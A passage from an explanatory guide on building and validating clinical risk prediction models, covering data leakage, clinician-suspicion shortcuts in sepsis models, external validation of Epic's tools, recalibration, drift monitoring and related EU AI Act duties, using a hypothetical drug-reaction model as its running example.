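P is the number of coefficients the team considers, including those it later drops. S is the calibration slope the team expects on new patients before any correction, usually 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model will explain, on the Cox-Snell scale, whose maximum is about 0.33 when 5% of patients have the event. The team has to estimate R² in advance, for instance from earlier studies.

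If the team considers 30 coefficients and expects the model to reach an R² of 0.049, which is 15% of the maximum, it needs about 5,340 admissions, including 267 with a reaction. With 100 coefficients it would need about 17,800. Other criteria give the sample size needed for other purposes, such as estimating the overall event rate precisely, and the team needs the largest sample size that any criterion gives.

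Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of the logistic regression models for yes-or-no outcomes were built with data from fewer patients than the recommended minimum. More flexible methods need even more data. Hu and colleagues also cite a study in which random forests, which combine many decision trees, could require over 20 times as many events per candidate variable as logistic regression. If that held for the drug-reaction model, the team would need more than 5,300 reactions and over 100,000 admissions.

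Small samples also make individual predictions unstable. Hu and colleagues point out that the same procedure, applied to different samples from the same population, can give one patient very different risk estimates. The AUC may hardly change between these models, yet a patient's estimated risk could be 6% in one and 14% in another, on opposite sides of the alert threshold.

### Testing with the development data

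Setting aside a test set leaves fewer patients for training. Internal validation estimates performance on new patients from the same source while using all the development data.

In tenfold cross-validation, the team divides the patients into ten groups, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. Bootstrap correction estimates how much the model's apparent performance exceeds its real performance:

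1. Fit the model to all the data and measure its AUC on the same data, say 0.88.
2. Draw a new sample of the same number of patients, allowing repeats, and build a model on it from scratch.
3. Measure that model's AUC on the new sample and on the original data, and note the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and average the differences, which might give 0.03.
5. Subtract the average from the apparent AUC, which leaves 0.85.

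Both methods work only if the team repeats every step that used the outcome, including the choice of variables. If the team picks the best 30 variables using the whole data set and cross-validates only the final regression, the result will still overstate the model's performance.

Here too, the team has to split or sample by patient, not by visit, so that all of a patient's admissions stay together. Otherwise the model can score well by matching returning patients on their age, diagnoses and kidney function. Returning patients are common in hospital data. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 422,534 admissions from 180,640 patients. It split the admissions by date, then removed from the later sets any patient who also appeared in the training set.

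However, patients who often return are usually sicker, so a test that excludes them no longer represents everyone on the ward. A hospital that will use its model on returning patients could report results for new and returning patients separately.

Internal validation cannot reveal errors that affect the entire data set. If every record contains an input recorded after the time of prediction, every round of cross-validation will contain it too.

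### Kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage. The examples in the table are for the drug-reaction model.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team reports the AUC on the admissions it used for training |
| Preparing data before the split | It fills missing creatinine values with an average that includes test patients |
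| Choosing variables before the split | It picks 30 out of 500 variables by their correlation with reactions in the whole data set |
| Duplicates | One admission appears under two identifiers, once in each set |
| Illegitimate inputs | An antidote order from day three |
| Temporal leakage | It trains on admissions from 2025 and tests on admissions from 2023 |
| Dependence between the sets | One patient has admissions in both |
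| Sampling bias in the test set | It removes patients whose diagnosis was doubtful |

Some kinds of leakage inflate performance estimates more than others. In a large data set, computing average creatinine from the training and test data together changes little, but using the combined data to choose 30 out of 500 variables can make pure noise look predictive. Earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because it also leads to overestimates of performance.

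Kapoor and Narayanan's survey made the problem of leakage widely known. They found 22 papers reporting leakage, which affected 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 41 papers, covering 648 affected studies across 30 fields. These totals do not measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected papers that had already found errors. They describe the survey's result as a lower bound.

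Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. Of the 92 studies that predicted an event during the current admission, 37 (40%) mistakenly used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. MIMIC's documentation warns against this because staff finalise the codes only after discharge.

Ramadan and colleagues trained three models to predict death in hospital from such codes alone. All three reached an AUC of about 0.97, better than published models that used far more of the record. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The experiment does not show how much the codes inflated the results of each of the 37 studies, some of which may have relied mostly on chronic conditions that doctors already knew about. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that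 the error is at least as common in hospitals' own data sets, but they could not test this.

They recommend using only data that the record system had stored by the time of prediction, since other timestamps can be misleading about when data became available. In the United States, for instance, coders mark whether a condition was "present on admission", but they add this mark after assigning the codes.

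The way developers define time windows can also cause leakage. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common case in which the data for patients with sepsis end when sepsis begins, while the data for other patients run until discharge. The model can then learn that a long stay, or a patient coming off a ventilator, means no sepsis. The drug-reaction model avoids this because it makes every prediction at hour 24.

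Some inputs are available at the time of prediction but nearly define the outcome. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care* cites a model that predicts hypertension from high blood pressure and another that predicts diabetes from high glucose. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), models without leakage were 92.5% to 97.5% accurate, and adding inputs closely related to the diagnostic criteria raised the weakest model's accuracy by five percentage points. A model that relies on such inputs may perform very well in evaluation and still be useless to a doctor who can read those measurements directly.

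### When the model relies on clinicians' suspicion

Ramadan and colleagues report that one of their models relied heavily on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which seems irrelevant to survival. They suggest this is because staff record such minor problems when a patient is stable. If so, the model was indirectly using the staff's judgement of the patient's condition.

The same can happen with information that is available in time, such as a blood test that a worried doctor orders at an unusual hour. The order is in the record when the model runs, so using it is not leakage, but a model that depends on such orders mainly identifies patients who a doctor already suspects are ill.

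*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard evaluations overlook this problem. The article contains no new data and relies mainly on studies from the United States.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. The inputs were demographic and provider details and the charges from the first day, which show what staff did but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission. Published models based on full records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. The comparison is loose because the published models used different patients from only two hospitals. The results show that data on staff's actions contain much of the information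 needed for prediction, but not that models with full records depend on those data.

A study of Epic's original sepsis model is more direct. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan and varied only which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 |
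| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

The signs of suspicion were antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one came before the patient met the criteria. Without the predictions made after that point, the model did no better than chance.

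### The formal argument

Yang and colleagues support their case with eight propositions. The starting point is that an order predicts an event if doctors' suspicion does so and if suspicion affects what they order. Their first proposition expresses this as a product:

P(order | event) − P(order | no event) = [P(order | suspicion) − P(order | no suspicion)] × [P(suspicion | event) − P(suspicion | no event)]

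Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 70% of the patients who will develop it and in 10% of those who won't. They order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they suspect and 20% of the rest. Then 69% of the patients who will develop sepsis get the test, compared with 27% of those who won't. The difference is (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.42.

The second proposition shows that adding informative orders to the inputs lowers the smallest error any model can achieve. Training minimises error regardless of where the information comes from, so a model that comes close enough to this minimum must use the orders. However, the third proposition shows that, under the same assumptions, the model's prediction adds nothing to what the doctor's suspicion and the other inputs already contain.

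The fourth proposition concerns models that are said to detect an illness already under way. Even a perfectly correct risk of a later event does not show whether the patient is ill now. In one example, two groups of patients have a 30% and a 70% risk of the later event. Those risks are compatible with current illness in 30% and 70% of the groups respectively, but also with 17% and 83%.

The fifth explains why a long warning time can be misleading:

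time from alert to event = time from alert to suspicion + time from suspicion to event

Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 14:00, the model raises an alert at 15:00 and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 20:00. The model appears to give five hours' warning, but the alert came an hour after the doctor ordered the culture. In practice, the gap between the doctor acting and the patient meeting the criteria may be large. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use as their outcome.

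The sixth and seventh propositions apply to a model moved from one setting to another. In one constructed example, half of the patients have the event, and doctors' suspicion is right 90% of the time in one group of cases and 60% in another. A model trained equally on both groups gives a risk of 75% whenever the record contains an order, although the true risks are 90% and 60%. In the second group its Brier score is 0.2625, worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone a risk of 50%. More generally, using a model in a new setting raises the Brier score above the best possible local score by the average squared difference between the model's risks and the best possible local ones.

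Under the last proposition, an alert counts as early recognition if it comes after the change in the patient became recognisable and before staff showed any sign of suspecting it. To establish when a change became recognisable, Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers see only the records available at each moment, without knowing what happened later.

### Objections to the shortcut argument

The propositions assume that a test order contains no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's suspicion and the model's other inputs. Performance data cannot confirm this, because a routine protocol could trigger the same test directly from the patient's condition and the data would look identical. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and present their conclusions as conditional.

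Predicting earlier is also harder for any model, because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no orders. When they counted only predictions made before signs of suspicion, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the decline in Epic's model is therefore probably unrelated to orders, although its larger drop suggests that orders contributed.

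Newer evidence shows that a model can predict sepsis accurately before doctors act on it. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's updated model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. The AUC fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the sepsis cases that the model detected, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order. This is strong evidence that not every sepsis model depends on doctors having already acted. However, staff could already see the model's alerts during the study, so some of the orders may have been responses to them.

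An Epic spokesperson also responded to Kamran and colleagues, telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and reported a positive effect on patient outcomes. This is a fair point, because a model that relies on clinicians' suspicion can still be useful, for instance by passing a night nurse's concern on to the day team. But it should not be sold as a system that finds patients before anyone else does.

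Deleting orders from the inputs is not a sufficient remedy, since worried staff also measure blood pressure more often. It is more informative to test the model separately on patients whom nobody yet suspects. The drug-reaction team could define signs of suspicion in advance, such as an unscheduled clotting test before hour 24, and obtain these invented results:

| | Reactions | With an alert | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
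|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sign of suspicion | 150 | 141 | 94% (89% to 97%) |
| No earlier sign | 350 | 274 | 78% (74% to 82%) |
| All | 500 | 415 | 83% (79.5% to 86%) |

The team's pass mark requires the whole interval to lie above 75%. The model meets it overall but not for patients without an earlier sign, who could benefit most from an alert.

### Risk of bias in published models

Reviewers of published models often use the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool (PROBAST) or its newer version for AI, PROBAST+AI. "Bias" here means a flaw in a study that is likely to distort its results, not a difference between patient groups. PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover four domains: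 participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a single "no" or "probably no" answer puts the whole domain at high risk of bias, and a study is rated low risk only if all four domains are. A high rating can therefore result from one serious error or one minor omission.

*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* found that models built from health records are still often rated at high risk of bias, mainly because of problems in the analysis. This is plausible because many studies have too few patients, ignore calibration or use codes assigned after discharge. The review also found that more complex algorithms did not consistently perform better.

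Ratings from different reviews are hard to compare. The sepsis review rated development and evaluation separately, while *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* describes only the 18 evaluation questions and allows an "unclear" rating. Poor reporting can also look like poor research. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the original PROBAST as its main tool because many of the studies it covered predated the AI version. The reviewers expected a full assessment with the new tool to mostly record missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

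The questions are more useful than the ratings for a provider under the Act, because a team that answers all 34 questions before its final test can still correct the errors it finds.

### From valid estimates to patient benefit

A valid estimate helps a patient only if staff see it, act on it in time and have an effective treatment. Each step reduces the benefit. Suppose pharmacists complete 60% of the reviews in time, and a timely review prevents 30% of the reactions that would otherwise occur. If, without any reviews, 500 of the 10,000 patients would have a reaction, the drug-reaction model would prevent:

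500 × 0.83 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 75 reactions

The hospital's existing rule already finds 70% of the patients at risk and, with the same reviews, would prevent 63 reactions per 10,000 admissions. Replacing it with the model would prevent only about 12 more, although the model's sensitivity is 13 percentage points higher.

Net benefit cannot show whether using the model prevents reactions, because it counts every reaction found as a full benefit, whether or not anyone prevents it. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, since staffing, patients and drugs change over time. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, which assigns the model to patients or wards at random. Randomising wards is often better than randomising patients, because a pharmacist who learns from alerts about some patients may also treat the others differently.

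Trials of this kind can be very large. For two groups with event rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of patients per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Compared with no reviews, the model would lower the reaction rate from 5% to 4.25%. A trial would need about 12,400 admissions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The difference between the model and the existing rule would be so small that a trial would need roughly 470,000 admissions per group, and more if it randomised wards.

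Researchers therefore often measure a step in the care process instead. Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 randomised quality improvement project in an emergency department that focused on how quickly patients received antibiotics after doctors and pharmacists got a sepsis warning. Faster treatment is a reasonable aim for patients who have sepsis, but a model with many false alerts may also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, so such trials need to count harms too.

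The evidence on the benefit of sepsis models is disputed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's original model did not shorten the time to antibiotics, whereas Epic points to studies with better outcomes. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* finds little evidence that the few models in use offer meaningful support at the bedside. Wong and colleagues did not design their large study of the updated model to measure deaths or other patient outcomes, so it does not settle the question.

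## Performance at other hospitals and over time

The drug-reaction model has passed its test at the invented hospital, but the company wants to sell it to other hospitals and keep it in use for years. It will also run on live records that sometimes contain wrong values. The model therefore needs separate tests of three properties.

| Property | Meaning | Test for the drug-reaction model | Closest legal basis |
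|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | The model works for other patients, in other hospitals | Run the unchanged model on another hospital's admissions | Articles 10(4) and 15(1) |
| Robustness | The model copes with faulty or unusual inputs | Delete or corrupt inputs and compare the output | Article 15(4) |
| Stability over time | The model still works in later years | Train on older admissions, test on the newest, then monitor | Article 15(1) |

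A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it might work well in ten hospitals this year but fail in all of them after doctors switch to a new blood thinner.

Article 15(1), in the text published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. No model gives identical figures every year, so the most sensible reading is that it must keep meeting its pass marks. Article 10(4) requires the data to reflect the setting of use. Under Article 42(1), a provider is presumed to meet this requirement if it trained and tested the system on data from such a setting. A company that trains and tests its model on data from hospitals like those of its customers therefore gains this legal presumption as well as better evidence.

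### Why performance changes

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. One cause is a different mix of patients. If a second hospital has a large geriatric department, the model will often have to estimate risks for patients over 90, who were rare in its training data. It may also become worse at ranking patients by risk (discrimination) because the patients are more alike. Age and kidney function, for example, help little on a ward where all the patients are old and have poor kidney function.

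The event rate can differ too. The rival model from the earlier comparison detects 60% of reactions and raises a false alert for about 9.5% of patients without one. At the invented hospital, where 5% of patients have a reaction, 25% of its alerts are correct. Suppose only 1% of patients have a reaction at another hospital, and the model's sensitivity and false alert rate stay the same. Among 10,000 admissions, it detects 60 of the 100 reactions and raises about 940 false alerts, so only about 6% of its alerts are correct.

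The predicted risks must then be wrong as well. The model raises an alert only when the predicted risk is 10% or more, so if its predictions were accurate, at least 10% of alerts would be correct. In practice, the share of correct alerts may fall less. If the second hospital has fewer reactions because its patients are healthier, fewer patients will have a predicted risk near the threshold, and the false alert rate will fall.

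Hospitals' coding and testing habits can make their data differ even when their patients are the same. One hospital may code bleeds more thoroughly than another, or test creatinine in everyone on arrival. *Transforming sepsis management* says that differences in patients, practice and data quality limit how well sepsis models generalise.

Finally, using the model changes treatment. By the earlier estimate, pharmacists' reviews would prevent about 75 of the 415 reactions among patients with an alert, leaving 340. The model predicted 440, so the ratio of observed to predicted reactions would be 0.77, below the team's minimum of 0.8. The model would appear to overestimate the risk because the reviews prevent reactions. The same feedback loop distorts data for retraining.

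### Faulty and missing inputs

Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The team can test resilience before launch by deliberately corrupting its test data. For example, it could delete all creatinine values, delay laboratory results by six hours, or send creatinine in the wrong unit, which makes a normal value look like severe kidney failure. After each change, the team checks how much the predicted risks change and whether the model still meets its pass marks.

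For some faults, the safest option is to give no estimate. If a value is impossible, for example, the software could reject it and tell staff that it cannot calculate a risk. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends defining such fallbacks in advance. If nursing notes are missing, a model that normally combines them with measurements could switch to a tested version that uses only the measurements. The paper proposes design principles without testing them, so it offers no evidence on how much these measures help.

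Withholding an estimate also leaves some patients without a reliable warning. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its updated sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that looked only at the published accuracy might not realise that these patients were left out.

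### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model, a form of logistic regression released in 2018, is the best-documented example of a model that performed worse at other hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and others published an external validation of the original version of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model's AUC was only 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* that, at an alert threshold of 6, the model in this study detected 33% of the sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

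Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics, a sign of doctors' suspicion, as an input. Its outcome labels were not based on clinical criteria. It also may not have generalised well.

A 2023 study that Patel and colleagues included found that the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 even among nine hospitals in the same network. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had the lowest AUCs. A hospital group therefore can't assume that a good result at one of its sites holds for the rest.

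*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites an even wider range for the first model, from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of this range reflects different methods rather than differences between hospitals, since the lowest figure matches the one Kamran and colleagues obtained by counting only predictions made before staff suspected sepsis.

### The updated model at four health systems

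Epic released the second version of the model in 2022. This version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on their own past data. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the update on 227,091 hospital encounters, using live data from right after each site introduced it. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

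| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The updated model performed better than the original at every site. The original's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 when it ran in the background. The remaining differences between sites matter to a hospital that wants to use the model. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer.

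The table also shows why a hospital can't work out its positive predictive value from the event rate alone. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were correct, because specificity was much lower there. The model did worse at the two sites with only specialised referral centres. Wong and colleagues think this is partly because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

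The study is large, and its use of live data makes it more realistic than most. However, every site had tuned the model beforehand, so the results apply to a locally tuned model and not to the one Epic delivers. They also provide little evidence about stability over time, since the periods covered ranged from two months at Emory to about 17 months in Oregon.

*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) describes a stricter test of generalisability. The researchers developed an index for intensive care patients with sepsis using data from one Boston hospital, then applied it unchanged to held-out patients from Boston and to all eligible patients at Emory and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. This design shows how a finished model performs elsewhere. The Epic study shows what a hospital can expect after tuning, which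 is more useful to a buyer who plans to tune the model.

### Other models from the same supplier

Patel and colleagues pooled external validations of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. Their review covers 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis row refers to the first version of the sepsis tool.

| Model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC | Lowest and highest AUC |
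|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

At other hospitals, the deterioration model performed about as well as Epic reported, and the readmission model only slightly worse. Some of the lowest figures come from unusual groups, such as 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, for whom the readmission model was little better than chance.

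Patel and colleagues found that at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. That percentage is almost certain to be high when studies are this large, so the range of AUCs is more useful to a hospital. They pooled only the AUC, so their review gives no overall estimate of calibration.

In one European study, the readmission model reached an AUC of 0.69 across 23,116 admissions at the cantonal hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. Patel and colleagues rate this study as a concern because Swiss patients and disease rates differ from American ones, but that difference makes it more relevant to a European buyer. Almost all the other evidence on Epic's tools comes from the United States, which is a serious gap for hospitals subject to the Act.

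### Can a model ever be "validated"?

*There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*, a 2023 article by Ben Van Calster and three other researchers, argues that a model's performance must vary because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. A successful external validation therefore supports a claim about one place and period, and researchers should study how much performance varies instead of declaring a model valid.

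The Epic results support this view. The AUC of one model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within a single network, so one more successful test elsewhere would not have settled whether the model works.

This seems to conflict with a law under which a notified body approves a model before sale, but less so if a certificate means only that a particular version met the legal requirements for its intended purpose, on the evidence available at the time. The Act also requires consistent performance over the lifecycle and monitoring after launch. Approval is still worthwhile because a model that fails its first serious test should not reach patients.

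Article 26 requires hospitals to use and monitor the system according to its instructions for use, but it does not expressly require them to test a model on their own patients before first use. The provider can close this gap by including a local test in the instructions. Wong and colleagues and Patel and colleagues both recommend local validation, and the evidence is strong enough that a provider of a sepsis or drug-reaction model should need a good reason to omit the test.

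Small hospitals may have too few patients for a meaningful test. They could pool data with similar hospitals, or the provider could test the model at several hospitals of each type and give the range of results. A buyer learns more from a range, such as "sensitivity between 68% and 85% at eight district hospitals", than from a single average.

### Testing and recalibrating at a new hospital

Suppose a second hospital buys the drug-reaction model. A local test could proceed as follows:

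1. Map the hospital's codes and units to the model's inputs, and compare the share of missing values with that in the training data.
2. Run the model silently, so that it calculates risks but nobody on the wards sees them.
3. Wait until the seven-day window has passed and staff have coded the outcomes.
4. Measure discrimination, calibration and the share of patients with an alert, and compare them with pass marks set beforehand.
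5. Recalibrate the model if necessary, and check the result on patients who were not used for recalibration.
6. Show the risks to staff only once the model passes.

Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, keeps the alerts from changing patient outcomes during the test. This is easiest before a hospital depends on the model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models silently, but the sites already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care.

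The silent period must last until enough reactions have occurred. The team wants the whole confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted reactions to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Even if the true ratio is 1, this takes about 95 reactions. A hospital where 5% of patients have a reaction needs roughly 1,800 admissions, while one where 1% do needs about 9,500.

If the model ranks patients well but gives the wrong risks, the hospital can correct them without retraining. Logistic recalibration uses the same small regression that measures calibration:

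logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. Suppose a well-calibrated model moves from a hospital with a 5% event rate to one with 1%, and nothing else about patients with and without reactions differs. Then b stays at 1, and a depends only on the two rates:

a = ln[(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.05 / 0.95)] ≈ −1.65

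A predicted risk of 10% becomes about 2%, and one of 40% becomes about 11%. The AUC stays the same, but if the hospital keeps its alert threshold at 10%, only patients whose old predicted risk was about 37% or more will still trigger an alert. Pharmacists will do far fewer needless reviews, but the model will miss more reactions. Whether the hospital should lower the threshold depends on how it weighs needless reviews against missed reactions.

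Bakumenko and colleagues list other methods, including temperature scaling, which adjusts only how extreme the predictions are, and isotonic regression, which replaces the straight line in the formula with a series of rising steps. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data. If the model ranks patients poorly at the new site, none of these methods can fix that, and the provider has to retrain the model, probably with local data.

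### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in the data or in the model's performance after deployment. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend setting up drift detection before launch. The system has to record inputs, predictions and later outcomes, track accuracy and calibration, and detect when new data begin to differ from the training data.

These checks run at different speeds because outcomes arrive late. For the drug-reaction model, a plan might look like this:

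1. Every day, software checks for missing inputs and impossible values, which usually point to a technical fault.
2. Every week, it compares the share of patients with an alert against the expected 19%.
3. Every quarter, the team compares predicted with observed reactions, overall and in important patient groups.
4. Once a year, pharmacists read a sample of charts to find out whether the codes still capture the reactions.

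The weekly check needs limits so that staff do not investigate every chance fluctuation. A hospital with 200 eligible admissions a week would expect 38 alerts. Limits set three standard errors either side of that number would be about 21 and 55, and chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in seven years. A sudden jump to 70 alerts would more likely come from a change such as new units for a laboratory result than from chance.

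Calibration takes longer to check. In one quarter, this hospital has 2,600 admissions and about 130 reactions, enough to measure the ratio of observed to predicted reactions to within about 17%. With an event rate of 1%, it would have only 26 reactions, and the margin would be about 38%. A hospital with so few reactions should combine a year or more of data, or pool its results with other hospitals.

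The plan should also specify what happens when a limit is crossed. The team first looks for technical faults, since retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the model. If the patients or their treatment have really changed, the team can recalibrate or retrain the model. If missed reactions become too common, the hospital should switch the model off and return to its old rule until the problem is fixed.

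The hardest case to interpret is a fall in reactions among patients with an alert, which could mean either drift or successful treatment. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard solution. In their study, sepsis rates did not change significantly after the alerts began, which suggests that the alerts had not greatly changed who received the sepsis label. The drug-reaction team could compare patients who were reviewed in time with those who were not, although late reviews may be more common at night and on wards with sicker patients. Withholding some alerts at random would give a clearer answer but is hard to justify when a missed reaction can be fatal.

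### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check whether it still meets Articles 8 to 15. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

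The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. They wanted to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, two providers of similar models may monitor quite different things. The guidance is due only three months before the high-risk rules apply to Annex III uses, but eleven months before they apply to medical devices.

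The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet, so in practice the monitoring duty should begin at the same time as the other high-risk requirements. Medical device manufacturers already have to monitor their products under the MDR and can add the Act's requirements to their existing plan.

Hospitals hold much of the information that a provider needs. The provider can count alerts from its own software, but only the hospital knows which patients later had a reaction. Before the sale, the provider should therefore agree with each hospital on which outcomes the hospital will report, how often and in what form. Monthly totals for each patient group may be enough to track calibration and would expose less personal data than individual records.

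### When retraining requires a new assessment

Monitoring is of limited use if the provider can't act on the results. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

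| Change to the drug-reaction model | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves all predictions unchanged | Probably not |
| Yearly recalibration within limits set out in the original assessment | No, if the provider keeps to the plan |
| Unplanned retraining with new inputs | Probably, since it can affect accuracy and robustness |
| Unplanned extension to children | Yes, because it alters the intended purpose |

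Planning changes in advance is therefore the main way to keep a model up to date without reassessing it each time. Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes from a new assessment if the system continues to learn after launch. The drug-reaction model may not qualify, because the company retrains it once a year and freezes it in between. Its planned changes are exempt anyway, because the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any system.

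A usable plan would need to be specific, because a notified body could not assess a promise of "regular improvements". For example, the plan could allow the company to refit the coefficients every year, using the same inputs and at least 10,000 recent admissions. The new version would have to meet all the original pass marks and perform no worse than the old one in any major patient group. If it failed, the old version would stay in use.

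How much a provider can plan in advance is still uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification. Changes to a medical device may also need the notified body's approval under the MDR, even if they are not substantial under the Act. For models already in use before the high-risk rules apply, providers had no initial assessment under the Act in which to plan changes.

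According to the legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification can take on the duties of a provider under Article 25(1). A hospital that recalibrates a purchased model on its own initiative risks taking on these duties. Hospitals are safer if the provider includes local recalibration in its original plan and tells them how to do it. Otherwise the law could discourage hospitals from correcting risk estimates they know to be wrong.

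### Cybersecurity

Article 15 has separate requirements for robustness, which covers accidental faults, and cybersecurity, which covers attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. Under Article 15(5), providers must take suitable measures against attacks such as manipulation of training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attempts to extract confidential information. For the drug-reaction model, this includes controlling who can change the training data or the alert threshold, and checking that each hospital runs the version the company released.

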